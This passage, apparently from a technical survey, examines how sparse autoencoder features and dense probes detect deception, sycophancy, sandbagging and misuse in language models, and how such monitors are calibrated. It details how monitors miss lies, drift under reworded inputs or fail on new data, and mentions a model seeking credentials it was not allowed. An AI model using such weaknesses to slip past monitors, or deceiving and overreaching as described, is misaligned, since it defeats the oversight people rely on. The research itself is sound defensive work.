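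SAE features brought no clear gain. Moustafa and colleagues say they did help some probes in the last two rows, where a harmful request puts pressure on the model, but the largest improvement in AUROC there was 0.01. With SAE features, one probe caught 36% of the lies about hazardous knowledge instead of 20%, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it also raised more false alarms.

The kind of lie mattered far more than whether the probe used dense or SAE inputs. On a different kind of lie, the probe trained on DolusChat tended to score honest answers higher than lies, and its AUROC of 0.35 was worse than guessing. The model's activations after the follow-up question did contain usable information, since a probe trained on them for that kind of lie reached 0.79.

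Dense probes have the same difficulty on other data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a dense probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a simulated trader was asked to confirm its story about insider trading, 0.706 on the trader's original report, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on each of those tasks scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

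Describing directions in words helped narrow the gap. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most and had a language model describe each one from the examples at its two extremes. The language model also rated how well each contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on the trader's report and 0.662 on sandbagging. These directions don't come from an SAE, but the result suggests a better way to select features than searching their labels for "lie".

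### A measure of sycophancy

SAE features have beaten a simple baseline at detecting sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The measure in Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), *The Hypocrisy Gap*, works as follows:

1. Ask the model neutrally whether a claim is correct, using both true and false claims. Train a classifier to tell them apart from the SAE feature strengths. Its weights define a "truth direction".
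2. For each test question, score the true claim along this direction. Call the result T.
3. Tell the model that the user believes a wrong answer, and ask it to explain its reasoning and give a verdict. Average the feature strengths over the whole reply and score them along the same direction. Call this F.
4. Put both scores on a common scale and subtract. The gap is T − F.

A large gap means the model's activations fit the truth when the question is neutral but not when the model answers the user. As a baseline, Shiromani and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the verdict "user is incorrect" from that of "user is correct", before the model wrote anything. The first two columns below give the AUROCs for detecting replies that sided with the user. The third column gives the AUROC for F alone, with a low F treated as a sign of sycophancy.

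| Model | Gap | Baseline | Low F alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.731 | 0.421 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.549 | 0.453 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.639 |

In a second test, Shiromani and colleagues kept only the questions for which the truth classifier indicated that the right answer was available to the model. On these questions, the gap scored between 0.55 and 0.74, again above the baseline.

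The gap beat the baseline on all three models, but the baseline was no better than guessing. On Qwen, the 90% interval for the gap, 0.486 to 0.614, includes 0.5. F alone did better than the gap on Gemma and Llama, so comparing the model's belief with its explanation may add nothing. F also averages over every token the model wrote, including the verdict that determines the label, while the baseline uses only the prompt. The study didn't include a dense probe, so it doesn't show that the SAE was needed.

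Fine-tuning the SAEs on part of the sycophancy data raised the AUROC to 0.964 for a larger Gemma model and 0.943 for a Mistral model, compared with baselines of 0.693 and 0.730. Shiromani and colleagues caution that these SAEs are specialised for this benchmark and may not work on other kinds of deception. They also did not try to keep individual features interpretable, so a reviewer could no longer tell which concept triggered an alarm.

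### When SAE probes do better

The most extensive comparison of SAE and dense probes, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers many subjects besides deception. The researchers used 113 classification tasks and activations from Gemma-2-9B to test whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improves performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first with SAE probes among the candidates and then without them.

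With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve the average score when labels were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they also failed to beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

Kantamneni and colleagues found some conditions that favoured SAE probes, such as reading the whole text. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of the data sets. Using each feature's maximum over all tokens raised that win rate to 19.6%, but the dense probes still read only the last token. When they added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

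SAEs with a higher L0 also made better probes, which fits the evidence from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that a low L0 damages the dictionary.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, had more success with SAEs, using a dictionary of about 512,000 features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given enough labelled examples, SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation across tokens beat last-token dense probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. However, the comparison did not include dense probes that weight the tokens, the method that removed much of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The SAE probes also generalised worse than the dense probes in two of four tests on text that differed from the training data, such as other languages after training on English.

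Taking the maximum across tokens suits SAE features because it preserves a concept that appears on a single token. It makes less sense for the raw activation vector, where one number usually mixes many concepts, and Tillman and Mossing found that it didn't help dense probes.

### Three reasons a feature can be silent

A "deception" feature that reads zero during a lie has three possible explanations:

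- **The feature is inactive, and its label is right.** The model may produce a false statement without representing it as deception. In a game whose rules reward bluffing, for example, it may represent the statement as a good move.
- **The feature is active, but the encoder missed it.** Its score may have fallen just short of the threshold, or overlap with other features may have lowered it.
- **The label is wrong or too broad.** The feature may respond to text about deceit, such as a story of betrayal, and not to the act of deceiving. Absorption is another case, because the "deception" feature then stands for only some lies.

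A calibrated inclusion probability could reveal only the second. Suppose a "deception" feature overlaps with no other and has a base rate of 0.01, a strength of 1 when active, and a noise variance of 0.1. The encoder sets the feature to zero unless its dot product with the vector exceeds 1. Dot products of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore both give zero, but the inclusion probability is 0.36 at 0.9, where the zero may well be a miss, and 0.001 at 0.3, where it almost certainly isn't.

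The correct inclusion probability is close to zero both when the feature is inactive and when it is mislabelled, so this probability doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature with a misleading label. The feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all, although anyone relying on the label would expect it to work in both languages. Translation is enough to expose this problem because everyone agrees on what the French phrase means, but there is no such simple test for deception.

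A feature's label can also name a concept when the feature responds only to a few words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few of each feature's associated tokens into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features fired, depending on the model, layer and data set. A similar test for deception would insert words like "betray" and "trick" into honest answers, and compare the features' activity on those answers with their activity on lies told in ordinary language.

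### Which explanation fits the results

The evidence suggests that choosing features by their labels loses more information about lying than the encoder does. When Moustafa and colleagues let a classifier use every SAE feature, it did about as well as a dense probe, so the encoder had kept most of that information. Cundy and Gleave's SAE detector fell well behind when it could use only features with suitable labels. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that much of the information is in features nobody would choose from their labels.

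Tillman and Mossing tested the effect of the threshold directly. They replaced the feature strengths with the encoder's raw scores, which include scores just below the threshold that would otherwise be set to zero. When they took the maximum over all tokens, the two versions performed about equally well. We would expect this if an important feature usually clears its threshold somewhere in a text. The result doesn't rule out misses by individual features, because the classifiers used about 1,000 features and the others could make up for a missed one.

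Steering experiments, which raise or lower a feature while the model writes, are harder to interpret. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried more than 100 features related to deception, identity and scheming in Llama 3.3 70B, and turning down the deception features one at a time didn't stop the model from lying. The same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. The deception labels may have been wrong, but a feature can also respond to a lie without causing it.

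Anthropic found that strongly raising a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made Claude Mythos Preview less likely to search for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, often because it refused the task as unsafe. A feature with a sensible label can therefore push behaviour in the opposite direction from what the label suggests.

### Re-running the transcripts with slower inference

The encoder explanation can be tested on the game transcripts without training a new dictionary. A researcher would keep the same SAE, layer and tokens, and replace the encoder with one of the slower methods that give inclusion probabilities. The test also needs honest replies from the same game, such as those of players who really are Liberals. For the "deception and betrayal" feature, the possible results are:

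| Probability during lies | Probability during honest replies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Low | The encoder missed the feature |
| Near zero | Near zero | The feature is inactive or mislabelled |
| Higher | Equally high | The feature responds to the game, or the slower method is fitting noise |

Checking the raw encoder scores first takes less compute than running slower inference. If the scores fall just below the threshold during lies and far below it during honest replies, lowering the threshold may be enough. Slower inference is worth the extra compute when overlapping features make the raw scores ambiguous.

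The comparison should use changes in odds as well as probabilities. Suppose the feature is active on one token in 1,000 in ordinary text, and a lie multiplies its odds by 55. The probability that it is active is then only about 0.05, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would treat it as inactive. A researcher who compared lies with honest replies would still see the difference. The feature's base rate is also likely to be higher in a game where many players lie than in ordinary text, so using the ordinary rate would make the probabilities too low.

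A result near zero needs a second check, because the factorised and truncated approximations can both produce false zeros. With a truncated method, the researcher should add the deception features to the shortlist by hand.

If the probabilities stay near zero after these checks, better inference with that dictionary won't make the feature a useful detector. The next step would be to train a dense probe on the same activations. If the probe separates lies from honest replies in new versions of the game, the activations contain a signal that the labelled feature doesn't capture. A probe that works only on the original version may have learned something incidental, such as the wording of the replies.

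### The trouble with labels for deception

To measure a detector's calibration, we need to know which responses were deceptive, and each of these studies settles that in its own way.

Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts information earlier in the conversation. A reader can check this without knowing what the model believes. But the definition leaves out answers that mislead by omission, and it could include honest misreadings.

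The test sets in Moustafa and colleagues define lies by what the model believes. Researchers first question the model in a neutral setting to establish its belief, then look for a different answer under pressure. This definition is closer to the usual meaning of a lie, but it assumes the belief stays the same in both settings. A model that is unsure might give different answers without any intent to deceive.

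Shiromani and colleagues use their own truth classifier to decide whether a model "knows" the truth. The classifier's mistakes carry over into the labels for what they call hypocritical sycophancy, and the test can't detect these mistakes.

Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, then removed the ambiguous ones. This gives cleaner data for comparing probes but excludes cases where a probability of 0.4 or 0.6 might be right. A detector could therefore look well calibrated on the remaining responses but be badly wrong on the ambiguous ones, where a human reviewer would most want help.

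Errors by the judge also distort calibration. When Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to judge answers, it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Suppose such a judge is wrong on 9% of lies and 9% of honest answers alike. Among responses with a true probability p of being deceptive, the share that it labels deceptive is:

0.91p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.82p

When a perfectly calibrated detector gives responses a probability of deception of p = 0.9, the judge labels 83% of them deceptive, so the detector looks somewhat overconfident. At p = 0.01, the judge labels 9.8% deceptive, so the detector seems to understate the risk by a factor of ten. The second error would dominate in real use, where most responses are honest.

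Wrong labels can make a good feature look bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences but often disagrees with the labels in a standard grammar data set. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On those examples, the single feature was right more often than the dense probe.

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them by subtracting 0.09 from the observed share and dividing by 0.82. This works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They are probably related, because subtle lies are hard for both to catch. If both miss the same lies, the detector will look better than it is.

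A developer can label lies without a judge by instructing a model to lie about facts stated in the prompt, because the correct label is then known in advance. But these lies may produce different activations from lies that a model tells without being instructed to. Probes trained on DolusChat scored some other lies as less deceptive than honest answers, so good calibration on one kind of lie is little evidence of it on another.

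## Misuse monitors with thresholds set on held-out data

Inclusion probabilities depend on a model of how activation vectors arise, and any part of that model can be wrong. A developer can avoid relying on such a model by keeping an ordinary SAE and calibrating only the monitor's final score. The developer runs the monitor on held-out data, meaning examples not used to build it, and uses the results to set the alarm threshold or to turn scores into probabilities.

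The approach suits misuse better than deception, because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful without knowing what the model believes. It also doesn't rely on feature labels, because a calibrated final score gives the probability of misuse directly, at least for inputs like the held-out ones.

### Thresholds from harmless examples

The simplest way to set a threshold needs no examples of misuse. The developer picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 2%, runs the monitor on harmless inputs, and sets the threshold at the score that only 2% of them exceed, which is the 98% quantile.

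*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a monitor of this kind called SAEgis. It looks for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered so that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) misreads them. The model divides each image into tokens, as it does with text, and the SAE has 32,768 features, of which up to 64 are active per token. SAEgis works in four steps:

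1. Score every feature on 800 clean images and 100 altered ones. The score is higher if the feature reaches a high peak or is active on many tokens.
2. Select the 256 features whose average score rises most on altered images.
3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active on each token, and average the counts.
4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the 98% quantile for 100 other clean images.

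Setting the threshold takes only clean images, though some altered ones are needed to choose the features. In tests with the same kinds of images and attacks, the version that reads a single layer flagged one to three of 100 clean images and caught 79% to 99% of the altered ones.

### The guarantee and its limits

A hundred images is a small sample for a 2% target, since only two of them lie above the threshold. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove how far the true false-alarm rate can exceed the target. If the developer sets the threshold for a target rate q on m fresh harmless examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no higher than:

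q + √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

With a target of 2% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limits are:

| Harmless examples | Highest true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.4% |

The formula covers every possible distribution of scores, so it is often pessimistic. If no two scores are equal, we can calculate the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a threshold with two of 100 clean images above it. Over repeated samples, this rate averages 3.0% and exceeds 6.2% one time in 20. The SAEgis paper states a guarantee of at most 2%, but this is certain only for the 100 images used to set the threshold.

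The guarantee also requires the fresh examples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the inputs the monitor will score. Examples used to build the monitor don't qualify, because its scores on them may be unusually low.

As Chen and colleagues point out, controlling false alarms does not limit missed cases. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee, but with a 2% false-alarm target it would catch only 2% of misuse.

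Their own detector misses many cases. It learns what safe responses look like from about 206,000 safe examples per model and treats unusual responses as suspect. One version clusters the safe examples by their SAE features, then measures how far a new response lies from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features most often active on safe data. Another version adapts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

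Chen and colleagues tested both versions on six language models with harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the versions caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe cases, depending on the model. A dense probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught between 88% and 96%. These figures use thresholds set from the test results, so the experiments don't test the guarantee.

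Monitors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of unsafe cases at a fixed false-alarm rate. On Qwen3-8B, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.917, but at a 5% false-alarm rate one caught 43% of unsafe cases and the other 58%. The dictionary itself added little to AUROC on average. Over the five larger models, the two versions averaged 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for a mixture of normal distributions fitted directly to the activation vectors.

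### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A quantile threshold gives an alarm but no probability. A developer who also has labelled examples of misuse can convert scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve to the labels:

P(misuse | score s) = sigmoid(As + B)

The developer chooses A and B to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A small sample can be enough to estimate these two numbers, but the result will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape from the one assumed.

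Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and averages the labels of neighbouring groups that are out of order. Suppose six examples, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means misuse. The third and fourth are out of order, so both get 0.5, and the final probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit any rising curve but overfits small samples. Here, it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 from only two examples each.

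Neither method improves detection, since both leave the order of the scores unchanged apart from ties (assuming A is positive).

Both also assume that misuse is as common in real use as in the held-out data. If half the held-out examples are misuse, a calibrated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one real request in 1,000 is misuse, the correct odds are 999 times lower, and the probability is about 0.009. With Platt scaling, the developer can correct for this by subtracting 6.9 from B. The correction works only if the real rate is known and if misuse and harmless requests each look the same as they did in the held-out data.

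### What a feature's strength indicates

Calibration can also start with a single feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate how likely a particular strength is to signal a particular concept. They take a fixed list of concepts and record the feature's strengths on text belonging to each one. If p(s | c) is the density of strength s for concept c, the probability of the concept is:

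P(c | s) = p(s | c) / Σ p(s | c′)

The sum runs over all the concepts on the list. This is Bayes' rule with every concept equally likely in advance.

For example, suppose a feature's strength averages 6 on requests for help with fraud and 2 on all other requests, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. A strength of 5 is then 2.7 times as likely for a fraud request as for another request, so the formula, which assumes equal starting probabilities, gives a 0.73 probability of fraud. If only 1% of requests involve fraud, the correct probability is 0.027. A monitor would therefore have to use realistic rates as its starting probabilities.

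Using a feature's activation strength helps when the feature responds to several concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active features for each of four word classes, such as nouns and verbs. In a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 features, roughly 18% of the listed features were on all four lists, compared with about 38% for the model's own neurons. It is hard to tell the word class from whether such a feature is on, but its strength may still distinguish the classes.

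The method is designed to suppress concepts inside a model. It multiplies a feature's strength by one minus the probability of the unwanted concept, which leaves the feature mostly intact when it probably signals something else. In all 25 comparisons on Gemma, this harmed the model's text prediction less than the alternatives did. This suggests that the probabilities are useful, but it doesn't test their calibration.

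These probabilities differ from inclusion probabilities because they take the encoder's output as given. If a monitor used them for inactive features too, every zero would get the same probability. Multiplying the factors for several features can also overstate the evidence. If two features each make fraud 2.7 times as likely, multiplying gives a factor of 7.3, but if both respond to the same word, the second adds no evidence and the correct factor is still 2.7.

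### Choosing which features to monitor

A developer who searches thousands of features for ones that track misuse will find some that match the labels by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* limits the share of such false discoveries with a statistical method called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it is generated without using the labels. The method then works as follows:

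1. Train one classifier on the real features and the copies together, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
2. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
3. For each possible cutoff t, count the features with W at or below −t. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so this count estimates how many useless features have W at or above t.
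4. Add one to that count, divide by the number of features with W at or above t, and choose the smallest t for which the result is no more than the target, such as 10%.

The test case was sentiment in film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M. Of 512 candidate features, 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so on average no more than about 13 of them should be false discoveries. This target applies to feature selection and doesn't limit the monitor's false-alarm rate.

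Two limitations weaken the result for misuse monitors. The guarantee depends on the copies following the same distribution as the real features, but the experiment drew the copies from a normal distribution, whereas a real SAE feature is exactly zero whenever it is off. The experiment also considered only the 512 features with the highest average strength out of 32,768, which would probably exclude a feature for a rare kind of misuse. Yet the feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of the reviews, which suggests that uncommon features can be informative.

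The paper concludes that the other 75% of the candidates carry no signal about sentiment, but failing the test doesn't prove this. If two features carry the same information, for instance, the classifier may give most of the weight to one, and the other could then fail the test.

A feature can also point in the right direction and still never fire when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial model with known concepts and matched each concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 concepts (77%) had a matched feature that never fired when the concept was present. Most of these matches were loose, since only about 11% of the concepts had a feature that met the usual standard of 0.9 cosine similarity. But 2 of 22 concepts also had a matched feature that never fired in a well-trained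 SAE, where the directions matched almost perfectly.

The share of close matches that never fired was unstable for the poor SAE. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter computing settings, 3 of the poor SAE's 18 close matches never fired. For the good SAE, the count was again 2 of 22. In a published SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of those matches never fired.

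Bal traced the two failures in the retrained good SAE to pairs of concepts with opposite directions. The SAE used one feature for each pair. Its encoder passes on only positive scores, so each feature fired for one concept in its pair and stayed at zero for the other.

Calibrating on harmless inputs can't reveal this fault. A monitor that relies on a feature that never activates raises no false alarms, so it satisfies any limit on false alarms while missing every case of misuse. To find the fault, a developer has to run the monitor on inputs that contain the concept.

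### When the inputs change

A threshold set on one kind of input can be badly wrong for another. SAEgis failed in three different ways when its test images or attacks changed:

- **The threshold was too low.** With features and a threshold chosen on everyday images, SAEgis flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images. These images activated more of the 256 features than clean everyday images did.
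- **The threshold was too high.** With features chosen for a different attack, the medical images activated fewer of them. Only one clean image set off an alarm, but SAEgis caught just 66% of the altered ones.
- **No threshold worked.** When the attack changed but the kind of image didn't, the counts for clean and altered images overlapped, and SAEgis caught 35%.

Fresh clean images from the new setting could correct the first two thresholds but not the third. Averaging the counts from three layers helped in all three cases. It reduced the false alarms from 41 to 13 and raised the catch rates from 66% to 91% and from 35% to 99%.

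Across all the tests with a new kind of image, 93% of the single-layer version's alarms were correct, compared with 68% for a method that used the activation vectors directly. On one pair of image collections, the direct method flagged every clean image. But this method only compared each image's vector with the average clean and average altered vectors, so a trained dense probe might have done better.

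Goodfire has also reported that SAEs have an advantage when inputs change. It compared methods of detecting personal information in text and found that SAE probes transferred best from synthetic training data to real data. Such transfer is useful when privacy rules prevent a developer from training on customers' messages. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result, and SAE probes did less well in the tests on unfamiliar text by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Tillman and Mossing.

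A monitor's threshold can also stop working even though the monitor still ranks true cases above the others. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Individual features detected individual names with an AUROC of 1.00, which stayed the same when the places and objects changed and when the sentence was reworded. But at a fixed threshold, false alarms rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects and to 4% with the rewording, while the features still caught every true case. A higher threshold would have removed the false alarms, because each feature still scored true cases above the others.

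Whether such a rise matters depends on what each error costs. Munigety imagined a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. If p is the share of drafts with an error, the expected cost per draft is:

p × (share of errors missed) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

Munigety assumed that 2% of drafts contain an error, that a missed error costs $50, and that checking a correct draft costs $0.42. Without a monitor, errors would cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. With one, a 1% false alarm rate would add about $4 and a 4% rate about $16, while missing one error in a hundred would add $10. The cheapest threshold caught 99% of errors with almost no false alarms, for a total cost of $8.96, even though 30% of the simulated inputs had changed wording.

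The best rule depended on the assumptions. If 20% of drafts contained errors, it became cheaper to raise an alarm when either the SAE feature or a simple hand-written rule fired. The estimated savings are also optimistic for real use, because the AUROC tests measured whether a feature could detect a name, which is easier than detecting that the model has chosen the wrong name.

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) found the same problem in monitors for harmful prompts. They trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and set the thresholds on ordinary prompts. They then varied the context, formatting or wording of each prompt without changing the request. AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every type of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions flipped. When misuse is rare, even a small share of flips can produce more false alarms than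 real detections.

Prompts that scored close to the threshold were the most likely to flip. Mei and Ma took prompts that a classifier had judged correctly and tried to predict which ones it would misjudge in at least two of ten new versions. Each prompt's original distance from the threshold predicted this with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Mei and Ma then used five other versions of each prompt to find about 20 features that changed consistently, and adjusted the distance for the effect of those changes. This raised the AUROCs to 0.935 and 0.958.

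These predictions used the correct labels, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have. But a developer could run the monitor on several rewordings of a request and send the request to a reviewer if the decisions differ. Each rewording would require another pass through the language model.

If the developer knows what the new inputs look like, a small labelled sample can recover much of the lost performance. Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources that their detector hadn't seen in training. The first version's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, because the detector treated unfamiliar text as unsafe. They then adjusted the scores separately in each cluster, multiplying by one number and adding another, as Platt scaling does before applying the sigmoid. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless text.

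The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, and false alarms on harmless text fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%. The correction worked because the unsafe examples and the new harmless text mostly fell into different clusters. However, the labelled sample came from the same sources as the test data. Harmless text from a third source could land in clusters the correction had marked as unsafe, and the developer would need new labels to find out.

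## A monitor that uses probabilities, worked through

A probability helps a monitor only if it leads to better decisions about which conversations to check. This section uses an invented monitor to show when it does. The monitor reads a million conversations, 100 of them deceptive. Its costs and error rates are illustrative, except where a named study measured them.

### Rare deception and false alarms

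Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are deceptive, and the monitor catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 deceptive conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

The calculation is simplest in odds. An alarm is 90 times as likely for a deceptive conversation as for an honest one (0.90 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds of deception by 90. This raises them from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, still far from even.

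Catching the last ten deceptive conversations would barely improve precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms and raise precision to 47%. Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), about software that detects intruders in computer systems. Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) reproduce the figures from a later version, in which a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring all alarms if many more of them were false.

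A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for AI agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in their inputs. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision works out at about 80% on its test set, where half the cases were attacks. Its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

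A developer can raise the base rate by checking fewer conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. If 5,000 conversations about such decisions contained 50 of the 100 deceptive ones, the invented monitor would flag 45 of those and about 50 honest ones. It would also miss the other 50 deceptive conversations, because it wouldn't check them.

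### When a review is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of a needless review, m the cost of missing a deceptive conversation, and p the probability that a conversation is deceptive. Reviewing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the review is wasted if the conversation is honest. Skipping it has an expected cost of pm. Reviewing is cheaper when pm > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c / (c + m)

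*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. If c is 1 and m is 50, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 0.02. The costs that Munigety assumed for misaddressed replies, $0.42 and $50, give a cutoff of 0.008.

With c = 1 and m = 50, reviewing every alarm from the invented monitor is worse than having no monitor, because an alarm means only a 0.9% chance of deception. Suppose the 660 highest-scoring alarms include 60 of the 90 real cases. The chance of deception is then 9% for those 660 alarms, well above the cutoff, and 0.3% for the rest.

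| Policy | Needless reviews | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Review every alarm | 9,999 | 10 | 10,499 |
| Review only the top 660 alarms | 600 | 40 | 2,600 |

The same rule can apply to a single feature. In the two-feature example, "deception" had an inclusion probability of 0.07 when "fiction" was the likelier explanation. If an active "deception" feature always meant a deceptive conversation, the expected loss would be 3.5 for skipping this case and 0.93 for reviewing it, so the monitor should send it to a reviewer. A monitor using a code based only on the most likely support would skip the case, because that code gives "deception" a strength of zero. A monitor using the factorised approximation would also skip it, because that approximation put the probability at 0.0006.

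But an active feature doesn't always mean deception. If only a quarter of the tokens on which the feature is active come from deceptive conversations, the 0.07 becomes 0.0175, just below the cutoff. The base rate matters even more. In the example, "deception" is active on 1% of tokens. If it were active on one token in 10,000, the same activation vector would give a probability of 0.0008, and skipping the case would be right.

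### From tokens to a conversation

A reviewer needs one probability for the whole conversation, and the probabilities for individual tokens don't determine it. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and "deception" has an inclusion probability of 0.002 on each. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the feature is active on at least one is:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ = 0.63

If the feature is active on either all 500 tokens or none, the probability that it is active on any of them is 0.002. The expected number of active tokens is 1 in both cases, but the first response is far above the cutoff of 0.02 and the second is far below it.

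Real text lies between these extremes. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts after the feature activates, and found that it fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. If "deception" came in runs of 50 tokens, the response would have ten independent chances instead of 500. The probability would then be 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 0.02, which is almost exactly the cutoff. Whether the response gets reviewed therefore depends on the assumed run length, which ordinary SAEs don't model.

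Tokens can also share an error. If a dictionary has merged "deception" with "fiction", every token of a short story may give the same weak evidence of deception, and 500 such tokens are no stronger evidence than one.

Counting the same evidence more than once can cause large errors. If ten tokens each double the odds of deception, treating them as independent raises the probability from 0.01% to 9%, but if all ten respond to the same phrase, the correct figure is 0.02%. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply evidence as if it were independent. Their probabilities are usually too extreme, but they tend to rank cases correctly. The error would therefore not show up in AUROC, but it would cause needless reviews if the monitor used a cost-based cutoff.

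Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how much the combining rule matters on long inputs. They trained dense probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts, and tested them on prompts that typically ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
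| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The window works better because it requires evidence from several neighbouring tokens, but not from the whole prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in Anthropic's misuse monitor, averaging a probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one stray token can't flag a whole conversation.

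No single rule for combining token scores suits every concept. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as medical emergencies, and found that averaging over tokens worked better than taking the maximum. They suggest that the stakes depend on the whole context, whereas a cyberattack request can fit in one sentence. The rule also has to match how the probe was trained. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes trained on the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC when scored by their maximum over all tokens.

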